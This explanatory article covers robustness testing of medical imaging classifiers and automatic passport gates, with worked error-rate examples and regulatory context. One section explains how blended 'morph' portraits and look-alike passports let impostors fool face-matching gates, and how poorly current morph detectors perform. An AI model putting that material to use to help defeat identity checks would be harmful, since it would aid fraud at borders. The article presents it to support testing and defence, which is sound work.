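A pathology laboratory cuts tissue into thin slices, dyes them and scans them under a microscope. The amount of dye, the thickness of the slice and the scanner's colour response vary between laboratories, and poor focus, dust and air bubbles can spoil part of a slide.

Testers can imitate a change in dye more accurately than by shifting colours. If a dyed spot lets through a share *t* of the light, then *k* times as much dye lets through

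$$t_k = t^{\,k}$$

With 30% more dye, the share of light passing through a nucleus falls from 50% to 41%, while the share passing through pale tissue falls only from 90% to 87%. The nucleus therefore stands out more, which uniformly darkening the image would not reproduce. For a slide with two dyes, the software estimates how much of each dye every pixel contains, changes those amounts and computes the new colours.

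Evidence from real hospitals comes mainly from Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. *WILDS* (2020) turned it into a test of whether a classifier works on slides from hospitals that were not in its training data. The test contains about 456,000 patches, each 96 by 96 pixels, cut from 50 slides from five hospitals. The classifier predicts whether the centre of each patch contains tumour, which is true of half the patches.

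*Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) reports a recent run with DenseNet-121, trained on three of the hospitals.

| Where the test patches came from | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The three training hospitals | 96.6% | 3.4% |
| First unseen hospital | 78.7% | 21.3% |
| Second unseen hospital | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the classifier was of little use at the second unseen hospital. But DenseNet-121 is an old design, so these figures do not show how well current pathology models perform at new hospitals.

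Staining probably explains much of the loss. *WILDS* cites earlier work on similar slides that found staining to be the main difference between hospitals. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (2023) explains that tumour patches and healthy patches from the training hospitals differ in average colour, so a network can separate many of them by colour alone. That rule fails when another laboratory uses more dye. The hospitals also treat patients at different stages of cancer, which changes the shape of the cells, so correcting the colours might not recover all of the loss.

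The accuracy figure for the training hospitals also overstates how well the classifier does on new patients there. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the test patches from those hospitals come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so the classifier had already seen other tissue from the same patients, stained with the same dye. The drop in accuracy at an unseen hospital therefore reflects both the new hospital and the new patients. A tester could separate the two effects by also holding out some whole slides from the training hospitals.

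A property for this use might read (the figures here and in the properties below are illustrative):

- *On slides with 70 to 130% of the laboratory's reference amount of each dye, from every scanner model in use, the system marks tumour in at least 95% of the slides that contain it and in at most 10% of those that do not, at each hospital separately.*

By the rule of three, supporting the first figure requires a classifier to miss none of 60 independent tumour slides from each hospital. Camelyon17 has only ten slides from each hospital, and cutting them into tens of thousands of patches does not increase the number of independent slides.

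### Skin photographs

Skin photographs vary with lighting, focus, hair and whatever else is next to the mole. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole by drawing on the skin in violet ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested whether the ink affects a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device for the European market. They photographed 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas), first without ink and then with it. They also cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink. The numbers of false alarms below are calculated from the published percentages.

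| Pictures | Melanomas found | Specificity | False alarms among 107 moles | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 of 23 | 45.8% | 58 | 0.922 |
| With ink, cropped | 23 of 23 | 97.2% | 3 | 0.993 |

The ink did not change the mole or the diagnosis, and photographing each lesion twice rules out most other explanations for the false alarms. The classifier had trained on more than 120,000 pictures. The researchers suspect that ink was more common in the training pictures that showed melanomas, and that the network therefore learned to treat it as a sign of cancer.

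The AUROC fell much less than the specificity. Ink raised the melanoma scores of the harmless moles enough that many moles crossed the fixed alarm threshold, but most still scored below the melanomas. A developer who reported only the AUROC would have missed most of the problem. Raising the threshold would not solve it, because the classifier could then miss melanomas in unmarked pictures.

Cropping gave better results than the original unmarked pictures, perhaps because it also removed hair and other skin around the mole. Cropping takes little effort, but it has to be done the same way every time.

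The same group later found a similar weakness with scale bars, the small rulers that some cameras print on a picture. According to Physician's Weekly, four of the scale bars cut specificity to between 0 and 43.9%, while sensitivity did not change significantly. At 0%, the classifier wrongly flagged every harmless mole. MedMNIST-C's skin corruptions include printed characters but neither ink nor scale bars, so a classifier could do well on that benchmark and still have both weaknesses. Because the mole stays visible, testers can paste such marks onto clean pictures, then confirm the result with a few pictures that have real marks.

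- *When ink, hair or a scale bar covers up to 20% of a skin photograph without touching the mole, the classifier still finds at least 95% of melanomas and clears at least 80% of harmless moles, and adding the mark changes its answer for at most 2% of lesions.*

### Eye photographs

A camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which shrinks in bright light, so a bright room can produce a dark picture. A pupil 3 millimetres wide admits a quarter as much light as one 6 millimetres wide. Software can imitate the effect of a small pupil by darkening the picture and then adding the noise of a dim image. An unsteady hand, a blink, poor focus and a cloudy lens in the patient's eye cause other faults.

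Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease. They found that the clinics could not always meet the system's requirements for image quality. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the system could give a result in ten minutes, while patients might otherwise wait up to ten weeks. But nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images.

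If a screening takes one photograph of each eye and each photograph has an independent 20% chance of being rejected, 36% of patients have at least one rejected. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist on another day, which was hard for those who could not miss work or travel easily. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected photograph showed a healthy eye. An earlier accuracy study on 25,326 Thai eye photographs had included only gradable ones, so it could not have revealed the problem.

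Refusals could also harm patients. Suppose the system refuses 20% of patients and half of those refused never see a specialist. Then 10% of the people with eye disease go undiagnosed, however accurate the system is on the pictures it accepts.

Google later changed the study's procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the ungradable pictures, instead of the clinic automatically referring every such patient, as Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes. This spares some patients a needless journey, though it does not improve the pictures. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2022 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, discusses a later trial in the Thai screening programme, in which the system's specificity did not differ significantly from the human graders' 95.5%. According to the comment, the trial is more valuable for what it showed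 about delivering care than for its accuracy figures.

Richer countries have the same problem. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes research at Temple University in Philadelphia in which photographs from nine primary care practices were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. A company that tests its system only in eye clinics would overestimate coverage in the places that need screening most.

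- *With pupils at least 3 millimetres wide and nurses who have had the standard training, the system gives an answer for at least 95% of patients within three attempts, finds at least 90% of those who need a specialist and clears at least 90% of those who do not, at every clinic.*

### MRI and X-ray

An MRI scanner measures how strongly the body's signal contains patterns of different fineness and direction, and stores the results in a grid known as k-space. A Fourier transform turns the grid into a picture. One bad measurement in the grid therefore affects the whole picture, often by adding stripes, whereas a broken pixel in an ordinary camera affects only its own spot.

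In *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) simulated seven faults, three of them by altering k-space.

| Fault | How the software imitates it | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosts, as from regular movement | Weakens every third line of k-space | To 70% | To 45% |
| Ringing at sharp edges | Cuts off the outer part of k-space | Keeps 169 positions | Keeps 107 positions |
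| Stripes from interference | Adds two false peaks to k-space | 0.45 times the largest value | 1.05 times |
| Noise | Adds noise to both parts of the signal | 7% of the brightness range | 15% |
| Uneven brightness | Darkens the picture towards its edges | 0.6 on the study's scale | 1.4 |
| Blur | Averages neighbouring points | 0.6 points wide | 1.4 points wide |
| Changed contrast | Raises brightness to a power | 0.8 (closest to no change) | 0.4 or 2.0 |

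The settings for ghosts can be translated into what a doctor would see. Weakening every third line to a share *α* leaves the original picture at a strength of $1-(1-\alpha)/3$ and adds two displaced copies, each with a strength of

$$g = \frac{1-\alpha}{3}$$

Each ghost has 10% of the original's strength at the weakest setting and 18% at the strongest. The researchers chose their settings by eye, but a tester could measure the strength of ghosts in a hospital's own scans and base the range on those measurements.

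They applied every fault at five settings to scans of 95 patients with brain tumours, taken at six Nigerian centres. Each patient had four types of scan, so this produced 13,300 corrupted scans. They then compared how five pretrained networks internally represented clean and corrupted versions of the same scans. A similarity score near 1 means that corruption barely changes the scans' positions relative to one another in the network's representation.

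3DINO, trained on about 100,000 scans of many organs, was the most stable. BrainIAC, trained on 32,015 brain scans, was the most sensitive, with similarity near zero for the faults in k-space. NeuroVFM was trained on the largest set, 5.24 million scans, and handled ghosts and blur well but stripes poorly. Neither a larger training set nor a focus on brains guaranteed stability. The networks also differed in design and training method, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

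Mielcarz and colleagues did not measure diagnostic accuracy. In a second experiment they ran a separate program, TumorSynth, which outlines tumours and healthy tissue, and compared its outlines on clean and corrupted scans. The Dice score measures the overlap between two outlines *A* and *B*:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

The overlap score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Ghosts changed the outlines most, with an average score of 0.79 at the weakest setting and 0.69 at the strongest. Noise had the second-largest effect. The score measures how stable the outlines were, not how correct, because a program that made the same mistake on both scans would score 1.

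Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal compared outlines with the true tumour, but only in simulated patients. One network's overlap score was 0.990 on clean scans and 0.986 at the second level of noise, then fell to 0.486 at the third and 0.089 at the fifth. Testing only up to the second level would have shown almost no decline. They cite 0.75 to 0.86 as the minimum overlap that radiotherapy planning generally requires.

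Changing the contrast cut the score of Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal's network to 0.241 at level three but had little effect on TumorSynth. The two studies used different settings, and TumorSynth's developers also designed it for scans of any contrast. A result for one program therefore does not show which faults matter for another.

In X-ray images, noise depends on the radiation dose. If a pixel receives *N* photons, random variation is about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of the signal, or 1% for 10,000 photons and 2% for 2,500. A faint shadow that blocks 3% of the beam is therefore three times as strong as the noise in one pixel at the higher dose, but only one and a half times as strong at the lower dose. MedMNIST-C simulates this with four kinds of noise, and also adds blur and changes in brightness and contrast. Testers can also use X-rays from other hospitals. *An autonomous agent for auditing and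 improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) trains on one collection of 224,316 chest X-rays and tests on another of 112,120 from different hospitals and scanners.

- *In brain scans with ghosts of up to 10% of the original's strength, the classifier finds at least 95% of tumours and clears at least 90% of scans without one, on each scanner model in use.*

### What device regulators ask for

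The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has its most specific requirements for software that diagnoses eye disease from photographs of the retina. Section 886.1100 of the device regulations requires the maker to describe how the camera's characteristics affect performance and to state minimum camera specifications. Clinical tests must cover the expected conditions of use and measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. The maker must also train users to take good pictures, test the effect of that training, and warn users about anything that lowers image quality. These requirements address many of the problems in the Thai clinics.

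Section 892.2080 covers software that moves urgent X-rays and other scans to the front of the queue. It requires the label to list compatible scanners and imaging procedures, and to describe situations in which the software may fail, such as when image quality is poor. In nonbinding draft guidance from January 2025 on devices that use AI, the FDA also recommended reporting results for subgroups, which can be defined by hospital or imaging equipment.

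The European Union's Medical Device Regulation sets more general requirements. Software must perform reliably and repeatably in its intended use, and its maker must set minimum requirements for the hardware it runs on and keep collecting clinical data after the sale. Software that analyses tissue slides falls under a separate regulation for laboratory tests, which requires evidence of repeatability, rules for collecting and handling samples, and control of known sources of interference. Uneven staining would fall under these requirements, though the regulation does not mention it. Article 15 of the AI Act will later also apply to many of these products.

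The melanoma classifier that wrongly labelled ink-marked skin as cancerous reached the market under an older European directive, which the current regulation replaced in May 2021. The regulation requires more clinical evidence but does not list which marks to test. None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for dark photographs or blurred scans. Even the American rule for eye software does not specify how many cameras and operators the manufacturer must compare.

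## Border control

An automatic passport gate photographs a traveller and compares the picture with the portrait in the passport's chip. A neural network turns each picture into a row of numbers, and software calculates how similar the two rows are. The gate doesn't choose from a fixed list of labels, because the traveller is usually new to it. If the similarity score reaches a set threshold, the gate opens. Otherwise the traveller tries again or goes to an officer. NIST calls this one-to-one matching, as opposed to one-to-many matching, which searches a whole database for a face.

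Border agencies have more control over conditions than carmakers do, because they choose the camera and lamps and can hang blinds to block sunlight. Most travellers want the gate to recognise them, so they will take off a hat when asked. A few try to pass as somebody else, which hospital patients rarely do.

### Two kinds of error from one threshold

Write *s* for the similarity score and *τ* for the threshold. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of genuine travellers' comparisons that the gate wrongly rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts:

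$$\text{FNMR} = P(s < \tau \mid \text{same person}), \qquad \text{FMR} = P(s \ge \tau \mid \text{different people})$$

In an invented example, scores for different people follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Scores for the same person have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Backlight lowers the same-person mean to 0.70 and changes nothing else.

| False match rate | Threshold | False non-matches, normal light | False non-matches, backlight |
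|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.495 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.001% | 0.612 | 3.0% | 18.9% |

The operator could undo the damage in the first row by lowering the threshold to 0.395, but false matches would then rise to 0.7%, 14 times the intended rate. A robustness property for a gate therefore has to fix the false match rate while it limits false non-matches:

- *At the threshold in use, the gate rejects at most 1% of genuine travellers at every tested level of the condition, and accepts at most 0.05% of comparisons between different people.*

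*On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (Apila, 2026) gives these two figures as the targets for the central matching service of the EU's Entry/Exit System, which records the faces and fingerprints of visitors from outside the EU.

Testers must also measure false matches under the condition being tested, because poor light can make different people look alike. In *Lights, Camera, Matching* (2025), Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues cite their earlier finding that false matches increase when both photographs are underexposed or both are overexposed.

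By the rule of three, showing the first half of the property requires 300 genuine travellers with no rejections, and showing the second requires 6,000 independent comparisons with no false matches. A small group can supply many comparisons, since 300 people form 44,850 pairs, but pairs that share a person are not fully independent.

### Light, height and movement

The ranges and limits in this table are illustrative. The false match rate stays at 0.05% throughout.

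| Condition | Range | Highest false non-match rate | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlight | Background 1 to 10 times as bright as the face | 1% at every level | Blinds, lamps, exposure |
| Head angle | Up to 15° in any direction | 1% at every angle | A screen beside the lens |
| Height | Eyes 1.1 to 2.0 m above the floor | 1% in every 10 cm band | A camera that moves up and down |
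| Glasses | Clear lenses, with and without reflections | 1% for each | Lamp position, a request to remove them |
| Mask | Up to just below the eyes | 5% | A request to lower it |
| Motion | Head moving sideways at up to 0.3 m/s | 1% at every speed | Shorter exposure |
| Age of document photo | 0 to 10 years | 2% in every year | An officer's check |

Backlight can leave a traveller's face underexposed if the camera sets its exposure by the average brightness of the picture. If a window fills 30% of the picture and is 20 times as bright as the face and everything else, the average brightness is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 1, or 6.7 times that of the face. The camera then captures only 15% as much light from the face as it would without the window. Setting the exposure by the face avoids this.

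The camera's height affects the angle at which it captures a traveller's face. If a traveller looks straight ahead from 1 metre away, a camera 20 centimetres above or below eye level captures the face at an angle of 11°. For a wheelchair user whose eyes are 50 centimetres below the camera, the angle is 27°. *V-MAD* (Borghi, Franco and colleagues, 2024) notes that travellers at real gates rarely turn their heads or tilt them sideways by much, and that the remaining variation is mostly up and down and comes from the camera's position.

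To estimate motion blur, suppose a person's eyes are 6 centimetres apart and appear 120 pixels apart in the picture. If the head moves sideways at 0.3 metres per second, it blurs by 12 pixels during a 1/50-second exposure and 3 pixels during a 1/200-second one. The shorter exposure needs four times as much light, which an airport can provide, unlike a car at night.

The operator cannot replace an old passport photo. If passports last ten years and people renew them at a steady rate, half of the photos are more than five years old. A traveller whose face has changed may fail at every gate until the passport expires, so testers should report results by photo age instead of averaging over all travellers.

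### One bad period in the morning

In this invented example, 1,000 travellers an hour use a row of gates for 16 hours a day. For two hours each morning, a low sun shines through a window behind them.

| | Ordinary hour | Sunny morning hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected at the first attempt | 5 (0.5%) | 40 (4%) |
| Share of those rejected again | 40% | 80% |
| Sent to an officer | 2 | 32 |
| Officer's time, at 3 minutes each | 6 minutes | 96 minutes |

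One officer can check 20 people an hour, so the queue grows by 12 each hour. After two hours 24 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait over an hour. But the false non-match rate for the whole day is 0.94%, which meets a 1% limit, so a tester would find the failure only by measuring the morning separately.

The second attempt helps little because the sun is still there. If second attempts failed independently of the first, there would be 40 × 4%, or fewer than two, referrals an hour. *Why measure quality* (Grother, 2021) separates faults in the traveller's behaviour, such as a turned head or closed eyes, from faults in the system's design and lighting, which are typically systematic and persistent. A message on the screen can correct the traveller's behaviour, but design and lighting faults need a change to the building or the equipment.

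### Rules for face images

Quality rules keep difficult pictures away from the matching software. *A Quantitative Method for Shoulder Presentation Evaluation in Biometric Identity Documents* (Ridao, 2025) reports that passport portrait rules and the standard ISO/IEC 29794-5:2025 allow the head to turn or nod by about 5° and to tilt towards a shoulder by about 8°. Modern gates and kiosks automatically check pictures and reject those that break such rules.

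Open Face Image Quality (OFIQ) is a software framework that implements the standard. According to *Image Quality Assessment of Identity Cards* (Grote, Tapia and Rathgeb, 2026), it has ten measures of how the camera captured the picture, including sharpness, overexposure, underexposure and compression damage. Other measures assess the person, including their pose, their expression and anything covering the face. To check for even lighting, the software compares the two cheeks, which usually have similar skin tones. It converts each measure to a score from 0 to 100.

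A picture can break a rule and still be easy to recognise. For example, the standard requires square shoulders, which a face matcher does not need. Automatic checks also make mistakes. Ridao's program for judging shoulders rejected 16 of 82 acceptable portraits and accepted 5 of 39 unacceptable ones. Ridao was the only person who judged which portraits were acceptable.

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* tests whether quality scores predict failed matches, using photographs from US border crossings. It sets the matching threshold so that accurate programs reject 1% of comparisons between photographs of the same person, then discards the 1% of photographs with the lowest quality scores. A perfect score would remove every failure, but real ones leave some in place and work best on the very worst pictures. For self-service kiosks, which produce more bad pictures, the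 test discards 20%. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* reports that quality-scoring programs were improving gradually by September 2025.

Suppose 1% of pictures fail, and a gate that retakes the worst 5% lowers the failure rate among the rest to 0.5%. Out of 1,000 travellers, 50 have to pose again, though only about five of them would have failed. This is worthwhile if a new picture takes two seconds. Ibrahim, Alawar and colleagues (2025), in *A Lightweight Face Quality Assessment Framework to Improve Face Verification Performance*, report that a filter cut false rejections on police camera footage from 13.19% to 0.04%, but they do not give the share of pictures it kept, so we don't know how many it had to discard to achieve this.

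The Entry/Exit System keeps the picture from a visitor's first registration and compares later pictures with it, so a backlit first picture can cause problems on every later trip. Registration therefore needs stricter quality limits than a single crossing. Apila explains that guidance from Frontex, the EU's border agency, also requires a local comparison of the live face with the document before registration, to prevent people from registering under a forged or borrowed identity.

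### Stored photographs and live volunteers

NIST runs companies' face-matching programs on millions of photographs that US agencies have already collected. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) compared photographs from applications for immigration benefits with photographs taken at border crossings. The application photographs mostly followed the rules for portraits, but the border photographs often did not. The most accurate programs still rejected only about 0.3% of genuine travellers while accepting no more than 1 in 100,000 impostors.

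That is strong evidence about matching software, but tests on stored photographs leave out cases where the camera failed to take one. The US Department of Homeland Security includes these failures in its Biometric Technology Rallies, in which volunteers walk through complete systems in a test hall. In the 2021 rally, which tested 50 combinations of camera and matching program, three quarters of the errors occurred while taking the photograph, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* reports that the camera was again the main source of errors in 2022, when the best combination identified 97% of people in groups of two or four.

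If a system fails on 4% of people and three quarters of the failures happen at the camera, a test on stored photographs would show an error rate of only about 1%. However, the rallies tested identification against a set of known people, so their percentages are not false non-match rates for a passport gate.

The choice of photographs also affects how programs rank. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that in January 2026, one Entrust program ranked 178th when NIST compared border photographs with visa portraits, but 131st when it compared them with kiosk pictures. The second ranking is more relevant to an agency buying kiosks.

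### Errors that fall on one group

A system can meet an overall error limit and still have a high error rate for a small group. If 90% of travellers have a false non-match rate of 0.5% and the other 10% have one of 5%, the overall rate is 0.95%. The limits on false non-matches and false matches should therefore apply to each group separately. IAPP's *Tests of biometric image systems show promise during DHS 'tech rally'* (2023) notes that some systems in the 2022 rally performed differently for different demographic groups.

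Pangelinan and colleagues examined how much of such a gap comes from lighting. They used police portraits of white and African American women and compared photographs of the same woman with each other. To measure the gap between the two groups' scores, they used

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)/2}}$$

where *μ* is the mean score of a group and *σ* its standard deviation. White women had the lower scores, so at a single threshold they would tend to suffer more false rejections. Many of their pictures were overexposed, which wipes out detail in pale skin.

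The gap shrank by 46.8% when the researchers kept only the 1,000 pairs from each group whose two pictures were closest in brightness, and by 57.6% when they kept pairs in which both faces showed a varied range of brightness. Average scores rose for both groups.

This is encouraging for border agencies, which can change their lamps more easily than their matching software. But the researchers selected from existing pictures instead of relighting people, and the pairs they kept may have differed in ways other than lighting. They also measured scores, not rejections at a threshold, and false matches can follow a different pattern. Earlier studies they cite found that white people tended to do better on comparisons between different people. An airport could test the effect of lighting directly by photographing the same volunteers at one gate under several lamp settings and counting false rejections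 and false matches for each group.

### Masks and glasses

Ngan and colleagues used software to draw masks on border photographs and ran 152 face-matching programs on 6.2 million images. With the largest mask, which hid about 70% of the face, the best programs rejected about 5% of genuine travellers, compared with 0.3% without a mask. Some other programs that did well on unmasked faces rejected 10 to 40% of them.

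| Top edge of the mask | Increase in false non-matches, median newer program |
|---|---|
| Below the nose | About 6 times |
| Typical position over the nose | About 20 times |
| Near the eyes | About 30 times |

Asking travellers to pull their masks below the nose would remove most of the extra failures that masks cause. A second attempt with the mask still in place may not help, because the program is likely to fail on the same covering again.

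Masks on the live picture alone slightly reduced false matches in most cases. When both pictures showed masks, most programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold. This would matter for an airport that compares photos of masked passengers taken at check-in with photos taken at boarding, when they are still masked, but not for a gate that uses an ordinary passport portrait.

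The drawn masks left out some effects of real ones. A black mask could make a camera lengthen its exposure and wash out the skin around the eyes. The study did not test glasses, so it cannot support the glasses row in the table of properties. In the 2020 Homeland Security rally, 582 volunteers walked through real systems. When they wore masks, the median system identified about 77% of them and the best identified 96%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*.

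### Disguises and blended portraits

Deliberate changes to a face can affect matching at a gate, just as designed stickers can affect the classification of a road sign. A disguise that only hides the traveller's face lowers the match score, so the traveller is sent to an officer. Changes that raise the score for the wrong person, such as make-up that imitates the passport's owner, are the dangerous ones. An impostor can also borrow the passport of someone who looks similar, so a false match rate measured on random pairs of people underestimates how often such fraud would succeed.

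A more serious attack is to get a morph, a portrait that blends two people's faces, into a genuine passport before the journey. Both people may then be able to use the passport. A gate that takes video may make this easier, since one matching frame can be enough. If each frame had a 0.05% chance of a false match, 30 independent frames would have about a 1.5% chance of producing at least one, so testers should count false matches per crossing rather than per frame.

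Borghi and colleagues tested three morph detectors on 1,142 morphs and 612 pictures of 60 people. The pictures came from real gates, some of them at airports. The detectors compared the passport portrait with the live picture.

| Detector | Genuine portraits flagged when it misses at most 10% of morphs | When it misses at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Demorphing | 20.5% | 50.1% |
| DFR | 36.1% | 69.1% |
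| Siamese | 45.5% | 100% |

Even the best of these morph detectors would have to send half of all honest travellers to an officer to catch 99% of morphs. Borghi and colleagues found that combining several frames improved detection, partly because software can then ignore frames with bad light or a tilted head. A passport office could prevent the attack by taking applicants' portraits instead of accepting photos they bring.

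### Setting the threshold with artificial faces

An agency needs photographs of many people to set a face-matching threshold, and privacy law often makes real ones hard to obtain. In July 2026, Apila examined whether computer-generated faces could replace them. The study used a small face-matching network called EdgeFace and two collections of artificial faces, FLUXSyn-ID and Syn-Multi-PIE. Each threshold in the table was set for a target false match rate of 0.05%. The two rejection columns show results for real photographs, and the last column shows results for 2,175 morphs.

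| Faces used to set the threshold | Threshold | Genuine pairs rejected, controlled photographs | Genuine pairs rejected, varied photographs | Morphs that matched both people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUXSyn-ID | 0.518 | 0.00% | Less than 19.1% | 63.4% |
| Both collections | 0.597 | 0.08% | 19.1% | 29.9% |
| Syn-Multi-PIE | 0.663 | 0.66% | 34.5% | 7.6% |

The three thresholds promise the same security, yet they let through very different shares of morphs. A false match rate therefore cannot stand in for a separate limit on morphs, which might read (with an illustrative figure):

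- *At the threshold in use, at most 5% of blended portraits match both of the people who contributed to them.*

All three thresholds were also stricter than intended. On the controlled photographs, the false match rate was 0.0005% or less, at most a hundredth of the target. The artificial faces resembled each other too much, with an average score between different people of 0.107 in one collection and 0.199 in the other, compared with 0.015 for real faces. Some of the rejections in the table therefore occurred only because the thresholds were too strict, though a threshold that met the target exactly would have let more morphs through. A threshold can also be too loose. When Apila applied the FLUXSyn-ID threshold to Syn-Multi-PIE, 1.56% of comparisons between different people produced a match, about 31 times the target.

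Apila recommends using artificial faces for a first setting and real pictures from the place of use for the final one. That seems right, although the size of the errors might differ with a larger network. Conditions at a staffed border also fall between those in the two sets of real photographs, so neither column predicts the failure rate at a gate.

### How far the AI Act reaches

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A separate entry on border control covers systems for detecting, recognising or identifying people, except for the verification of travel documents. A gate that only compares a traveller with the portrait in the passport therefore appears to fall outside the list. Some doubt remains because the border control exception is for verifying documents,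 which is not quite the same as checking a face.

In a one-to-many search, by contrast, a border authority uses the live picture to look for a traveller in a database. This counts as identifying a person, so the entry on border control applies, and Article 15's requirement of appropriate robustness would apply from December 2027. Under the Act as passed in 2024, AI components of the Entry/Exit System that enter service before August 2027 need not comply until the end of 2030.

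The error targets of the Entry/Exit System apply to the central matching service, not to the thresholds that member states set for ordinary gates. An older Frontex guideline for automatic gates recommends fewer than 5% false non-matches at a false match rate of 0.1%, a recommendation that Apila considers out of date. An agency that wants a firm limit for backlight, height or old portraits would have to write it into its supplier contract.
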